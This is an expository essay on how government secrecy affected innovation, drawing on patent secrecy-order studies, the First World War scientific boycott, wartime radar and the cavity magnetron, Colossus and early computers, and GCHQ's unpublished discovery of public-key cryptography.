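The researchers could not count citations to the secret patents themselves, because nobody can cite a patent they cannot see. Instead, they counted citations to the older, public patents on which each secret invention had built. Suppose that an engineer patents an antenna in 1980, and that in 1985 someone else improves it and receives a secrecy order. Other inventors can still read about the original antenna, but not about the improvement. If the improvement would have inspired more work on such antennas, the 1980 patent should receive fewer citations after 1985 than a similar patent whose improvement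 was published.

The researchers matched the patents in two stages. They first paired each secret invention with open ones from the same technical class and filing year. They then paired the older patents these inventions built on, again by class and year, and required both to have received exactly the same number of citations up to the date of the secrecy order. Other inventors had therefore shown equal interest in both before the secrecy began.

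The main analysis covers orders that lasted more than three years. It compares 505 older patents that secret inventions built on with 1,244 that open inventions built on. While the orders were in force, patents in the first group received an average of 1.35 fewer citations than those in the second. De Rassenfosse and colleagues call this a 41% reduction, relative to an average of 3.31 for the two groups together. Relative to the open group's own average of 3.72, it is about 36%. A statistical model better suited to counts gives 29%. Citations did not catch up after the office lifted the orders. Five years later, the shortfall was 45% by the first method.

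Orders that lasted less than a year provided a useful test. The patent office did not publish patents before granting them in this period, and examination usually took about two years, so a short order hid nothing that would otherwise have been public. As expected, the researchers found that these orders had no effect on citations. They did find an effect when they replaced citations with a computer's measure of how similar later patents were in wording.

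The test of short secrecy orders isn't conclusive, because agencies may lift orders early on less sensitive inventions. The inventions with long orders could have belonged to military lines of research that civilian inventors were about to abandon. Matching on past citations makes this less likely but can't rule it out. The sample also leaves out any invention that was still secret when the data were collected.

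Secrecy again seems to have done less harm to those inside the government's research network. Citations from companies with Defense Department research contracts fell by 0.60 on an average of 2.20, while those from everyone else fell by 0.90 on an average of 1.26. Gross grouped the secret inventions by who owned them, whereas this comparison groups the later work by who did it.

Citations fell significantly only from inventors more than 500 kilometers from the older patent's owner. People who work near each other often share knowledge and problems, so they may reach the same ideas without reading the patent.

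Both patent studies measure work close to a secret invention, and an inventor who missed one lead may have followed another, so the studies don't show that secrecy slows a whole field by 40%. They also concern secrecy that the government imposed on particular inventions, often to the inventor's surprise, not projects that were set up to work in secret.

### When scientists lost contact with the frontier

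A broader loss of information occurred during the First World War, when scientists in the Allied countries lost touch with those in Germany and its allies. The break continued after the war because Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies until 1926. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) measured how the break affected research on both sides.

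Library stamps at Harvard show how long scientific journals took to arrive. Before the First World War, a leading German journal of analytical chemistry arrived about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took around 100. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918.

The share of citations that went to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85%, relative to research from home. Scientists went on citing the enemy's prewar research much as before, which suggests that they didn't know about the newer work, rather than that they had read it and refused to credit it out of hostility.

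Iaria and colleagues tested whether this ignorance reduced scientists' output by comparing fields that had depended on foreign research with fields that had not. American biochemists had relied heavily on Germany, and 32% of their prewar citations to the most important research went to countries that later became enemies, compared with 6% for American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year than they would have if their output had followed the same trend as the biologists'. Physicists in Italy, who were among the most dependent, lost an estimated 55% of their output.

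Losing access to the top 1% of papers, judged by their eventual citations, did at least twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3%. Output also fell far more among the most productive scientists than among others. In fields like American biochemistry, the chance of writing a paper that led to a Nobel Prize nomination fell almost to zero, but this estimate rests on only 234 nominated scientists because such papers were so rare.

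War disrupts research in other ways, but the results held when the researchers excluded chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons, and when they accounted for each country's war deaths. A similar pattern appeared among fields within the United States, where there was no fighting.

The boycott did not involve classification. German journals reached Harvard late, but they were not secret, and American scientists could still talk freely to each other. A secret project might do more damage than the boycott if it divided colleagues within a country, or less if the best researchers were all inside it.

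The study is relevant to how secrecy affects rivals, which the patent studies barely address. The scientists who suffered most were those who had depended on another country's discoveries. A country that leads a field could therefore slow its followers considerably by withholding its best results, at least if they have no spies and can't quickly make the same discoveries themselves. If other countries did the same, the leader would be slowed in the fields where it was behind. Germany led in biochemistry, but its biologists had also been reading American and British work.

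## Radar

Radar finds aircraft, ships and other objects by sending out radio waves and detecting the echoes. It measures an object's distance from the time the echo takes to return, and the object's bearing from the direction of the antenna.

Several countries developed radar in the 1930s, mostly in secret and knowing little of each other's progress. The US Navy demonstrated a set in December 1934, Britain ran its first successful test in February 1935, and German engineers were holding trials for their navy at about the same time. By 1939 Britain had a chain of 20 coastal stations, according to IMechE's *Radar and the development of the cavity magnetron*, and Germany had working sets too. French engineers were less secretive. Henri Gutton of the radio company SFR designed a device for detecting obstacles at sea, which the liner *Normandie* carried from 1935. He and his colleagues described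 it in a journal in 1939.

Engineers in different countries, and in different armed services within one country, solved the same problems independently. The harm from this duplication is hard to measure. The US Army and Navy ran separate programs with little coordination. Japan's army and navy hardly cooperated, and the country did not put its first complete radar into service until November 1941, although its engineers were unusually good at generating very short radio waves. Secrecy gave each service a reason to keep its work to itself, but rival services might have done so anyway.

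In Canada, lack of money was a bigger obstacle to radar than secrecy. The British Air Ministry told the dominion governments about radar in confidence in March 1939. Canada's National Research Council then asked its government for $105,000 to work on it. The government refused, as Redhead recounts in *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron and Its Introduction into Canada* (2001), and the council managed to find less than $6,000. Its radio section had five scientists when the war began.

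### The cavity magnetron

Britain's coastal stations used waves 10 to 13 meters long, which need very large antennas. The radars Britain was testing in aircraft used 1.5-meter waves, but their beams were so broad that the echo from the ground hid any target farther away than the aircraft's altitude. Microwaves, with a length of about 10 centimeters or less, would give narrow beams from small antennas, but generating them with enough power was difficult. Mark Oliphant, a physicist at Birmingham University, recommended developing a tube that would produce about one kilowatt at 10 centimeters.

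The cavity magnetron solved this problem. A heated cathode in the middle of the tube gives off electrons, and a magnet bends their paths so that they circle inside a copper block. As the electrons pass the openings of cavities cut into the block, they set off microwaves inside, much as air blown across the neck of a bottle produces a note.

Before the war, researchers discussed magnetrons fairly openly. Companies filed about 2,000 patents on them between 1920 and 1945, according to *The Cavity Magnetron* (Blanchard, Galati and van Genderen, 2013). Eric Megaw, who led the work at Britain's General Electric Company (GEC), debated the theory with a Dutch rival in the journal *Nature*. He and Gutton regularly visited each other's laboratories.

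John Randall and Henry Boot, two of Oliphant's physicists, were almost certainly unaware that anyone had already built a cavity magnetron. Most of their group was working on another microwave tube, the klystron. Randall and Boot were making detectors and needed a microwave source to test them. They worked out the basic design in one afternoon in November 1939. On February 21, 1940, their first tube produced 400 watts at 9.8 centimeters. It was a laboratory device with joints of sealing wax, and it worked only while a pump maintained the vacuum.

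The British government immediately made the work secret, but in April it brought in GEC to turn the tube into something an aircraft could carry. Megaw had a sealed version running by May 16. A lighter one followed in June, but at high power its cathode wore out too quickly.

Gutton had already solved this problem in France by coating a larger cathode with oxide. Megaw had seen the new cathode in June 1939, and the French had promised to send a sample, but the outbreak of war delayed it. In early May 1940, days before the German invasion, Gutton's superior Maurice Ponte brought two French magnetrons to GEC. The British did not tell Ponte about the cavities. Megaw put an oxide-coated cathode into the next British tube, which by about the start of July was producing 5 kilowatts according to Redhead, or 15 according to Blanchard and colleagues. The British tube would probably have taken longer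 to develop if France had guarded its cathode as closely as Britain guarded its cavities.

### The Tizard Mission and the Radiation Laboratory

Early in 1940 Henry Tizard, a scientific adviser to the Air Ministry, proposed giving Britain's military secrets to the United States and Canada in return for help with technology and production. Brittain notes in *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age* that the British hesitated to reveal the magnetron's design. Churchill approved Tizard's mission only on August 9, after the fall of France.

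Tizard's colleagues showed the magnetron to American officials and scientists in Washington on September 19. The Americans had been studying 10-centimeter radar but had no comparable source of power. Secretary of War Henry Stimson wrote in his diary that the country was getting a chance to start "two years ahead of where we were". On October 6 engineers at the Bell Telephone Laboratories switched the tube on and measured about 10 kilowatts.

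The next day they X-rayed it, found eight cavities where the British drawings showed six, and suspected a trick. Megaw explained by telephone that he had added two cavities to that tube and forgotten to update the drawings. This illustrates Quist's point about the value of conversation, because anyone working from the classified documents alone would have copied the outdated six-cavity design.

The demonstration persuaded the Americans to set up the Radiation Laboratory, a large microwave laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Bell had delivered five copies of the magnetron to the laboratory by December 2. In Canada, where nobody had known of 10-centimeter magnetrons before September, a factory was making satisfactory ones by early February 1941. Later improvements spread as quickly. In September 1941 a Birmingham physicist, John Sayers, found that wiring alternate segments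 of the block together greatly raised the tube's efficiency, in one comparison from 12% to 55%. Oliphant was in the United States at the time and told the Americans and Canadians, who immediately changed the tubes they were producing.

American engineers designed more than 150 kinds of radar around the magnetron between 1941 and 1944. Blanchard and colleagues estimate the resulting lead over German radar at two or three years.

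Secrecy probably delayed the project by a few months. GEC joined about two months after the first test, and the Americans had to wait roughly another five. Work sped up each time Britain let more people in, as one would expect if secrecy had been holding it back. But the newcomers also brought money and factories, and the United States eventually spent more than $2 billion on radar, by Brittain's figure. We therefore can't tell from the dates alone how much of the speedup came from information. Canada's experience suggests that information and money worked together. It received secret information in 1939 but lacked the money to use it, and made rapid progress once it had both.

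### Why the earlier inventors didn't get the lead

At least three other groups had designed or built cavity magnetrons before the Birmingham group did. The dates and outputs below come from Redhead and from Blanchard and colleagues.

| Group | Date | Output | Who could learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell Telephone Laboratories, US | 1934 | Not given | Anyone, from a patent issued in 1936 |
| Leningrad, Soviet Union | 1936–37 | 300 watts at 9–10 cm | Readers of a Soviet journal by 1940, and of an American one in 1944 |
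| Japan Radio Company and the Japanese navy | April 1939 | 500 watts at 10 cm | The Japanese navy and its contractor |
| Birmingham University, UK | February 1940 | 400 watts at 9.8 cm | Cleared people in Britain, then in North America |

The Bell patent was public but did not lead to any radar. Its inventor, Arthur Samuel, was among the five Bell specialists who met the British visitors in October 1940 to discuss the British magnetron.

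Nikolai Alekseev and his colleague in Leningrad could not increase the power of their tube without burning out the cathode. Megaw later solved much the same problem with French help, so the Soviet team may have suffered from its isolation. But the Soviet Union does not appear to have used the tube in any radar, and a better cathode would have mattered little if no one was going to use the tube. Bernard Lovell, a British physicist who worked on airborne radar, made a similar point in a 2007 interview, *A secret report by Hackenberg on the cavity magnetron*. He distinguished getting a magnetron to work on a bench from engineering a sealed tube for an aircraft. The Soviet researchers presumably had no reason to engineer such a tube.

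Japanese engineers kept improving their magnetrons and in 1941 built an all-metal one much like the British design. After the war Shigeru Nakajima, who had developed the Japanese tube, saw the British one in a London museum and at first could not tell it from his own. Japan is therefore a partial exception to some accounts, including IEEE AESS's *The History Column* (2019), which explain the outcome by saying that the other countries did not pursue their inventions. Japan never made the tube in quantity because it lacked factories and material for the magnets. Secrecy contributed by cutting its engineers off from researchers abroad.

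Germany may also have known the principle of the cavity magnetron. The Telefunken engineer Otto Hachenberg examined a captured British magnetron in 1943 and reported that the design copied a Russian one. Redhead, by contrast, writes that Germany had done no work on cavity magnetrons and that the capture astonished the Germans. The accounts are partly compatible, since Telefunken could have known of a Soviet design without expecting to find one in a bomber. Telefunken engineers had also patented cavity designs in the 1930s.

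Hachenberg told Lovell decades later that Hitler had ordered the company to ignore the magnetron and continue with the equipment it already had. This account is a secondhand recollection. Lovell remembered a similar order in Britain in 1940, when A. P. Rowe, the head of the British radar establishment, was told to move all his staff onto existing equipment. Rowe's deputy persuaded him to leave a small group on microwaves, and it carried on quietly while the head of Fighter Command urged everyone to concentrate on 1.5-meter sets. This resembles the protection from cautious superiors that Joseph and Poznansky describe, although Rowe knew about the work and allowed it.

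Most of Britain's rivals therefore had the basic idea, but Britain kept Germany from learning that the device had become practical and that the Allies were building their radar around it.

### Flying the magnetron over Germany

In January 1942 a team under Lovell began to develop H2S, a radar that used a magnetron to show a bomber's crew a map of the ground below. German defenses were certain to shoot down some of the bombers, and the magnetron was a solid copper block that a small explosive charge would not reliably destroy, so Churchill's science adviser, Lord Cherwell, wanted the team to use the more fragile klystron. In tests, a klystron set could detect a town at 10 miles and a magnetron set at 35.

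In *The Americans' reaction to the magnetron*, Lovell recalls that an American delegation including the physicists Isidor Rabi and Edward Purcell also warned the British in 1942 that Germany would use a captured magnetron against the Allies. Churchill approved the device's use in bombers that September, but the minister responsible forbade flying it over enemy territory until Soviet forces held the line of the Volga.

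The first raid using H2S radar was on Hamburg on January 30, 1943. Three nights later a bomber carrying a set came down near Rotterdam, the demolition charge failed, and the Germans recovered the magnetron.

Within weeks of the crash, the Germans set up a committee, whose minutes Bauer follows in *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology* (2009). It decided to copy the whole British radar, and it could show the first set from the production batch on June 1, four months after the crash. Making magnetrons in quantity was much harder. In June, two producers together made about six a week. Around the beginning of September, an attack destroyed the factory that made most of them, and the committee planned on about five a month from the remaining producer. The Germans had delivered about 35 sets of their own redesigned radar by mid-1944. Bauer estimates that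 they eventually built about 500, of which perhaps 100 were in operation when the war ended. The Allies made more than a million magnetrons, and Bauer estimates that the Germans made at most about 1,000.

Listening for Allied radar was easier than copying it, since a receiver did not need a magnetron. Germany introduced a receiver called Naxos in September 1943. Night fighters used it to find bombers, and submarines used it to detect approaching aircraft. Bauer thinks at least 2,000 such sets saw service. In July 1944 British signals staff recommended that bombers keep their H2S radar off until they were within 40 miles of enemy territory. The damage was limited, though, and the British calculated that bomber losses were lower after Naxos appeared than before.

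Lovell came to believe the caution had been a mistake. In *My paper on the story of the magnetron*, another part of the interview, he calculated that secrecy delayed the equipment by six months and led to the loss of nearly a million tons of merchant shipping. He thought the delay did little harm to the bombers, because they had other navigation aids, but mattered greatly to the aircraft hunting submarines. German submarines had receivers that could detect the older 1.5-meter radar in time to dive, but they could not yet detect microwaves.

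Lovell admitted that his figure was uncertain, and he was not neutral, since he had led the team that wanted to use the magnetron. Only 24 bombers had H2S at the start of 1943, so the final ban can't have grounded a large force for long. Most of a six-month delay would have to come from earlier disputes, such as the one over the klystron. Those disputes could also have delayed the naval radar, because it shared components with H2S. But if the Allies had used microwave radar over Germany six months earlier, the Germans would probably have captured a set and built their receivers earlier too, and an estimate of the delay's effect should account for that.

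The H2S team predicted in 1942 that Germany would need two years to develop its own microwave radar after capturing a magnetron, which was about right. Before the capture, Germany was delayed because its leaders didn't know about the Allied magnetron and saw no reason to invest in microwaves. Afterwards the Germans had the design, but bombing and shortages of engineers and materials kept them behind. Secrecy therefore explains part of the Allied lead, and Allied industrial strength explains much of the rest.

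The American objectors soon changed their minds. In the summer of 1943 the US Eighth Air Force found it could not bomb accurately through European cloud and urgently asked for H2S, according to another part of Lovell's interview with Web of Stories. American scientists, who had failed to get it working the year before, then developed a sharper version using 3-centimeter waves.

### Window

Window was much easier to copy than a magnetron. It consisted of strips of metal foil about half as long as the wavelength of the radar they were meant to jam. A cloud of strips dropped from an aircraft reflected so much of the signal that operators could not pick out the real targets.

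British researchers worked out how to use the strips in early 1942, and German researchers tested their own version, Düppel, at around the same time. Both countries realized that the strips would also blind their own radar, and held them back in case the other side learned to use them. Britain finally used them over Hamburg on the night of July 24, 1943. The strips confused German radar operators and the fighters they guided, and only 12 of 791 bombers failed to return.

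The two governments used the delay differently. The British tested Window against their own night fighters' radar, found it vulnerable, and by 1943 were obtaining an American set that coped better. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, stopped Germany's tests for fear of a leak. This also delayed work on a defense, so German engineers began serious work on one only after the attack. They added devices to their radars that used an aircraft's motion to distinguish it from drifting foil, and day fighters began hunting bombers at night by searchlight. German aircraft dropped foil over England too, but by then Germany had far fewer bombers to protect.

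Britain had better reason to delay using Window, the foil strips that jammed radar, in early 1942, when it still feared heavy German bombing, than in 1943, when most of the bombers over Europe were Allied. Some crews probably died because of the delay, but nobody can say how many, since earlier use would also have given German engineers an earlier start on countermeasures.

Window is also the best evidence in the history of radar about safety knowledge, at least in the sense of knowing how a system fails. Britain and Germany both hid a weakness from the enemy, but Britain let enough of its own specialists study it to begin correcting it, while Germany largely hid it from the people who could have done so. Germany didn't need to do this to keep the secret from outsiders, and it left German radar less prepared than it could have been. There is little evidence here about accidents or harm to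 radar operators.

### Publishing the wartime research

At their wartime peak, secrecy orders covered most radar patent applications. When the war ended, the US government released much of the research. The Radiation Laboratory kept some of its scientists on to write up what they had learned, and McGraw-Hill published the results in 28 volumes between 1947 and 1953. The volumes covered subjects from magnetrons and antennas to the crystal detectors that pick up microwave echoes, and became standard references for electronic engineers.

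Some of the effects on physics are well documented. While writing for the series, Purcell became interested in how molecules absorb microwaves, and this led him and two colleagues from the laboratory to detect nuclear magnetic resonance in solid matter in December 1945. This effect, in which atomic nuclei in a magnetic field respond to radio waves, is now the basis of MRI scans. Felix Bloch, who had spent part of the war on radar countermeasures, found it independently at Stanford within weeks, and the two shared a Nobel Prize in 1952. In 1947 Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford used microwave techniques to measure a tiny shift in the energy levels of hydrogen, which helped to found modern quantum electrodynamics. Laboratories also learned how to purify silicon and germanium through wartime work on crystal detectors, and Bell's engineers used germanium in the first transistor in 1947.

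Several of these discoveries came before most of the volumes were in print, so publication alone can't explain them. The physicists had learned the techniques in secret laboratories and then taken their skills, and often surplus equipment, to universities. MIT emerged from the war as a major federally funded research university, which MIT News traces to the Tizard Mission. Declassification still mattered because it let these scientists use what they knew, publish the results and teach students without clearances. The Defense Science Board (1970) shared the view, which Quist relays, that declassification increased the American lead in microwave electronics.

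The benefits of ending radar secrecy for later domestic work are clearer than the costs of the secrecy itself, which lasted only about five years for the magnetron. Gross found no measurable loss of follow-on invention for wartime contractors. Publication also helped other countries, since Soviet engineers could read the volumes as easily as American students could. If publication increased the American lead, as the board believed, American companies and universities must have made better use of the information than their rivals.

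## Codebreaking and the first computers

Codebreaking is the strongest case for secrecy, because a broken code is useful only until its user learns it has been broken. Germany needed years and scarce factories to make use of a captured magnetron, but it could have shut out British codebreakers with a small change to its cipher machines. Even the Defense Science Board, which favored far less classification in 1970, accepted that governments must often protect intelligence sources, because they "dry up if revealed".

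Codebreakers could still gain a great deal by sharing secrets with allies. Germany protected much of its radio traffic with Enigma, a machine that scrambled letters with rotating wheels. Polish mathematicians worked out the wheels' wiring at the end of 1932, with help from documents that French intelligence had bought from a German official. By 1939 the Germans had added more wheels, and Poland lacked the equipment to keep up. In July 1939, five weeks before Germany invaded, the Poles met British and French codebreakers near Warsaw, explained their methods and gave each country a replica Enigma.

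The British had been stuck on part of Enigma's wiring until the Poles shared their work. Britain's codebreaking center at Bletchley Park built on that work, and the mathematician Alan Turing designed a machine, the Bombe, to search for Enigma's settings. The British might eventually have learned the wiring from a captured machine, so nobody can say how much time the Poles saved them. Poland's disclosure did not give the secret away to Germany, since Germany went on using Enigma until the end of the war.

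### Colossus

Bletchley Park used its most advanced machine, Colossus, against a different cipher. From 1941 Hitler and the German high command sent orders to their army groups through a machine that the British called Tunny. Copeland (2004) explains in *Colossus Origins and Originators* that Tunny turned each letter into a pattern of five pulses and pauses, then combined it with another pattern produced by the machine's 12 wheels. The receiving machine produced the same wheel pattern and removed it. William Tutte worked out Tunny's structure in January 1942, although nobody at Bletchley Park saw one of the machines until the very end of the war.

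Five of Tunny's wheels either all moved or all stood still, which left a faint statistical trace in the messages. In November 1942 Tutte found a way to use this trace to work out the wheels' starting positions. Two of the other wheels, for example, had 41 and 31 positions, or 41 × 31 = 1,271 combinations. The codebreakers had to compare the message with the pattern for each combination and count the matches. The right combination would usually score a little above chance. For a message of 1,000 characters, this meant more than a million comparisons for just two wheels. A German engineer who learned of Tutte's method could have defeated it by making the five wheels move independently.

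The mathematician Max Newman led the effort to mechanize the method. His first machine, Heath Robinson, arrived in June 1943. It had to keep two paper tapes in step, and it was slow and unreliable. Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the Post Office's research station in Dollis Hill, had already proposed an electronic machine that would generate the wheel patterns itself. Bletchley Park doubted that a machine with so many valves (vacuum tubes) could work, because the valves in radios often failed. Flowers had learned from prewar research on telephone exchanges that valves lasted well if they were left on. He began building the machine without Bletchley Park's agreement, and it completed its first trials on December 8, 1943, after about ten months of work. Ten such machines were running around the clock by April 1945.

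Secrecy caused some waste. In *The COLOSSUS* (Randell, 1980), the engineers recall that they could not at first use the drawing office, so they drew their circuits freehand. The men wiring the panels did not know what the panels were for. Flowers had also worked on a device to find the range of aircraft by sound. He knew from secret briefings that radar would probably make it obsolete before anyone finished it, but he was not allowed to tell his colleagues. The interviews took place about 30 years after the events, and the engineers had no files to consult.

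The project also had great advantages, since Flowers's team had priority for parts and did not have to account for anything. When one engineer asked for another couple of thousand valves, an official wondered whether the team was shooting them at the Germans. This freedom partly fits Joseph and Poznansky's theory that secrecy protects unlikely ideas. But Flowers was not hiding the work from the people who doubted him, who knew about the plan and left him to it.

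Combining Tutte's method with Flowers's knowledge of valves depended on a personal connection. Turing had worked with Flowers on an earlier machine and suggested that Newman ask for his help. Bletchley Park's rules normally kept people from knowing what other sections did. Under a strict need-to-know system, Newman might never have met Flowers.

### ENIAC and the "First Draft"

In May 1943 engineers at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School began work on ENIAC, an electronic computer for problems such as calculating the paths of shells. It first ran in late 1945 or early 1946, about two years after Colossus, and had about 18,000 valves, compared with 2,400 in the later Colossi. The British team did not hear of ENIAC until around the end of the war, and there is no sign that the Americans knew of Colossus.

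Operators programmed both machines with cables and switches, which could take a day or more on ENIAC. A modern computer instead keeps its program in memory alongside its data, so it can change tasks in moments. Randell recounts that the ENIAC group was the first to design a practical machine of this kind, a successor called EDVAC.

The Americans were much quicker to share their work. The mathematician John von Neumann described the new design in the "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC", dated June 30, 1945, which soon circulated among researchers in the United States and Britain. The Army showed ENIAC to the press in February 1946, and that summer the Moore School presented the plans for EDVAC in a course of lectures.

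Flowers and a colleague, William Chandler, visited the United States for about six weeks in September and October 1945. At the Moore School they met von Neumann and ENIAC's designers, Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, saw the machine, and heard about the plans for EDVAC. They had more experience of running large electronic machines than anyone they met but could not mention it, so Britain learned from the American project without contributing anything to it.

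The British government maintained this secrecy for another 30 years. It refused Randell's request to declassify Colossus in 1972, then released a few photographs and a short description in October 1975. Ward (2013) reports in *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus* that the government also asked Randell to interview the designers, and that Mauchly was in the audience when Randell presented the results in 1976. By then ENIAC had been the subject of a long patent lawsuit, and as far as Randell could determine, nobody had mentioned Colossus in the testimony.

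### Did secrecy cost Britain its lead?

Britain was still ahead in computing in 1948, so the early history gives only limited support to the common view that this secrecy caused the country's later weakness in the field. A column in The Yorkshire Post, for example, argues that secrecy kept Britain from turning Colossus into a commercial industry, while the United States built one by sharing and developing ENIAC.

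Newman left Bletchley Park for Manchester University in 1945 and took two of his codebreakers with him. He needed money to build a computer. Douglas Hartree, an influential physicist, was invited to Bletchley Park to see the Colossi, specifically so that he would support the project. The Royal Society awarded Newman a grant in July 1946. Newman sent one of his former codebreakers to the Moore School lectures and explained the principles of von Neumann's design to Freddie Williams and Tom Kilburn, two radar engineers who had joined the university. On June 21, 1948, Williams and Kilburn's small prototype, the "Baby", became the first electronic computer to run a program stored in its own memory.

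Turing went to the National Physical Laboratory, where he designed the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE). His proposal cited the "First Draft" but was much more detailed. DEUCE, a commercial computer based on the ACE, remained in use until about 1970. Turing had wanted Chandler and another Colossus engineer, Allen Coombs, to build the ACE. They did not, but they built another computer, MOSAIC, from an early version of the design.

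A third British group had no connection with Colossus. Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge University attended the Moore School lectures and had a computer, EDSAC, running by May 1949. *Colossus*, a post on a retrocomputing forum, cites the laboratories at Manchester and Cambridge as evidence that Britain had enough people and momentum in computing despite the secrecy.

All three groups used the published American design, and two of them also had people who had worked on or with Colossus. Flowers thought the wartime experience was valuable. He recalled that once the engineers heard about stored programs, "we were able to go right ahead with their development". The veterans could not describe what they had built, but they knew that large electronic machines worked, and some of the officials they needed to persuade had clearances too.

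British companies would also probably have gained little from an earlier release. Colossus did not store its program, so its plans would not have taught them how to build a modern computer. They would have learned that thousands of valves could run reliably, but ENIAC showed this publicly in February 1946. Even if Britain had published everything as soon as Germany surrendered, its companies would have learned this only about nine months earlier.

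Secrecy probably did more harm to some people's careers. Flowers went back to telephone engineering, working on electronic exchanges, and received no public credit for Colossus for decades. He might have become a leading computer designer if he had been free to describe his work, though no one can tell how much difference that would have made to the industry.

Britain's later loss of its lead in computing has possible explanations other than the secrecy around Colossus. The United States had a much larger market and defense budget. *Why the Nation That Invented the Computer Lost Its Lead* (McLellan, 2019) discusses the work of the historian Marie Hicks, who blames Britain's decision to discard its women technologists. A full account of the decline would have to compare all of these causes, but people who blame the secrecy around Colossus usually don't.

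American codebreaking was secret too, but it helped create a commercial computer. After the war, several people from the Navy's codebreaking work helped found Engineering Research Associates (ERA). ERA built an electronic computer, Atlas, under a Navy contract, delivered it in 1950, and then sold a commercial version as the ERA 1101. Randell explains the name as a private joke, since 1101 is 13 in binary and one account called the secret computer "Machine 13".

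The Navy could keep its codebreaking secret while ERA sold the computer, because a general-purpose machine reveals little about what its first owner used it for. Colossus would have been harder to sell, since its design followed the method of attacking Tunny. The ERA case also fits Gross's finding that secrecy orders did less damage to government contractors. The United States also benefited from openness, if the Defense Science Board was right about the 1946 release of wartime computing research.

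### Public-key cryptography

Researchers working in secret sometimes make the same discoveries as those who publish. Turing, for instance, developed a statistical method at Bletchley Park that the mathematician Abraham Wald rediscovered and published as "sequential analysis". Two later discoveries in cryptography have reliable dates for both the secret and the published work, so they show how far ahead the secret researchers were.

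The first is public-key cryptography. Before the 1970s, almost everyone assumed that two people exchanging coded messages had to share a secret key beforehand, so the armed forces had to deliver huge quantities of keys safely. James Ellis worked on secure communications at GCHQ, the British agency that succeeded Bletchley Park. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls finding a wartime report from the Bell Telephone company about a way to protect phone calls. The recipient would add noise to the line and subtract it at their own end. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, even though the two callers had never shared a secret.

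Ellis wondered whether written messages could work the same way, and by January 1970 he had proved it was possible in theory. In *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, Singh compares the idea to a padlock. Bob leaves open padlocks at the post office, and anyone can use one to lock a box and send it to him. Only Bob has the key, which he never has to send to anyone.

Ellis was weak in number theory, so he left others to look for a practical method. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found one in 1973. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) describes a method in which the receiver picks two large prime numbers, multiplies them and sends out the product. Anyone can use the product to encode a message, but decoding requires the two primes, and working them out from a very large product takes an impractically long time.

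In an example with small numbers, the receiver picks the primes 5 and 7 and sends out their product, 35. To send the number 12, the sender raises it to the 35th power, divides by 35, and sends the remainder, 3. The receiver uses the primes to find two decoding powers. One is 5, because 5 × 5 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7 − 1. The other is 3, because 7 × 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5 − 1. The receiver then calculates 3⁵ = 243, which leaves 5 when divided by 7, and 3³ = 27, which leaves 2 when divided by 5. The only number below 35 that leaves both remainders is 12, the number the sender started with.

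Malcolm Williamson, another GCHQ mathematician, later found a way for two people to create a shared key in public. They agree openly on a number *x* and a large number *q*, and each picks a secret number, *a* or *b*. One sends the remainder of *x*ᵃ after division by *q*, and the other sends the remainder of *x*ᵇ. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power and takes the remainder again, so both get the remainder of *x*ᵃᵇ. An eavesdropper who sees both messages can't easily calculate it.

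Academics in the United States found all three ideas independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key cryptography in 1976 and published the method for sharing a key later that year. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed in 1977 with RSA, which is nearly the same as Cocks's method. The dates below come from the papers that Ellis lists.

| Idea | Written up at GCHQ | Public version | Gap |
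|---|---|---|---|
| Coded messages without a shared secret | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| A method using the product of two primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Creating a shared key in public | August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months |

Williamson had thought of the third idea well before writing it up, so the real gap for that idea was longer. GCHQ disclosed the work only in 1997, and at first published retyped copies. In *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, Campbell quotes a historian of mathematics who found this "thoroughly unsatisfactory", because nobody could check whether the agency had altered the text. Diffie nevertheless accepted the agency's claim. GCHQ released facsimiles of two of Ellis's 1970 papers in 2016.

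GCHQ did very little with its head start in public-key cryptography, partly because of the computers of the time. In *Front doors and strong locks* (Hannigan, 2016), the agency's then director said that the high cost of processing had made early development difficult. That cost would have held back researchers working openly too, and public-key cryptography became essential only with the internet.

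GCHQ's mathematicians were also unsure that the methods were secure. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, Williamson (1976) wrote that he had "come to doubt the whole theory" because he could not prove that his method was secure. According to Campbell, Williamson wanted help from someone who knew more number theory. The academics had no proof either, but they could publish their methods and let mathematicians everywhere try to break them. Secrecy deprived GCHQ of this outside criticism, a loss that Quist describes, and seems to have made the group too cautious rather than too confident.

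A third explanation is that GCHQ didn't see what the idea was for. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that soldiers get their keys through the chain of command and rarely need to write to strangers, whereas businesses do so all the time. He adds that the British never thought of digital signatures, which use the same mathematics to prove who sent a message. He goes too far in saying that they didn't see their discovery as a way to distribute keys, since Ellis recalls that the work began with that problem. But Schneier is probably right that a wider range of people would have found more uses.

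Open publication quickly led to new uses, including military ones. Campbell reports that a leading American designer of systems for verifying arms control treaties first learned of digital signatures from *Scientific American* and started work at once. By 1986 RSA was running inside monitoring equipment around a Soviet nuclear test site. The STU-III, a secure telephone that was the first American military device to use public-key cryptography, also came in the 1980s. The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars* reports that when Diffie met Ellis in 1982, Ellis told him only that "you did more with it than we did".

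Campbell suggests that GCHQ's secrecy made the world less secure. At most, publishing at once would have given everyone the basic idea six years earlier and a practical method about three years earlier. The effect on products would have been smaller because computers were so slow. But GCHQ gained almost nothing from the secrecy, because it wasn't using its advantage.

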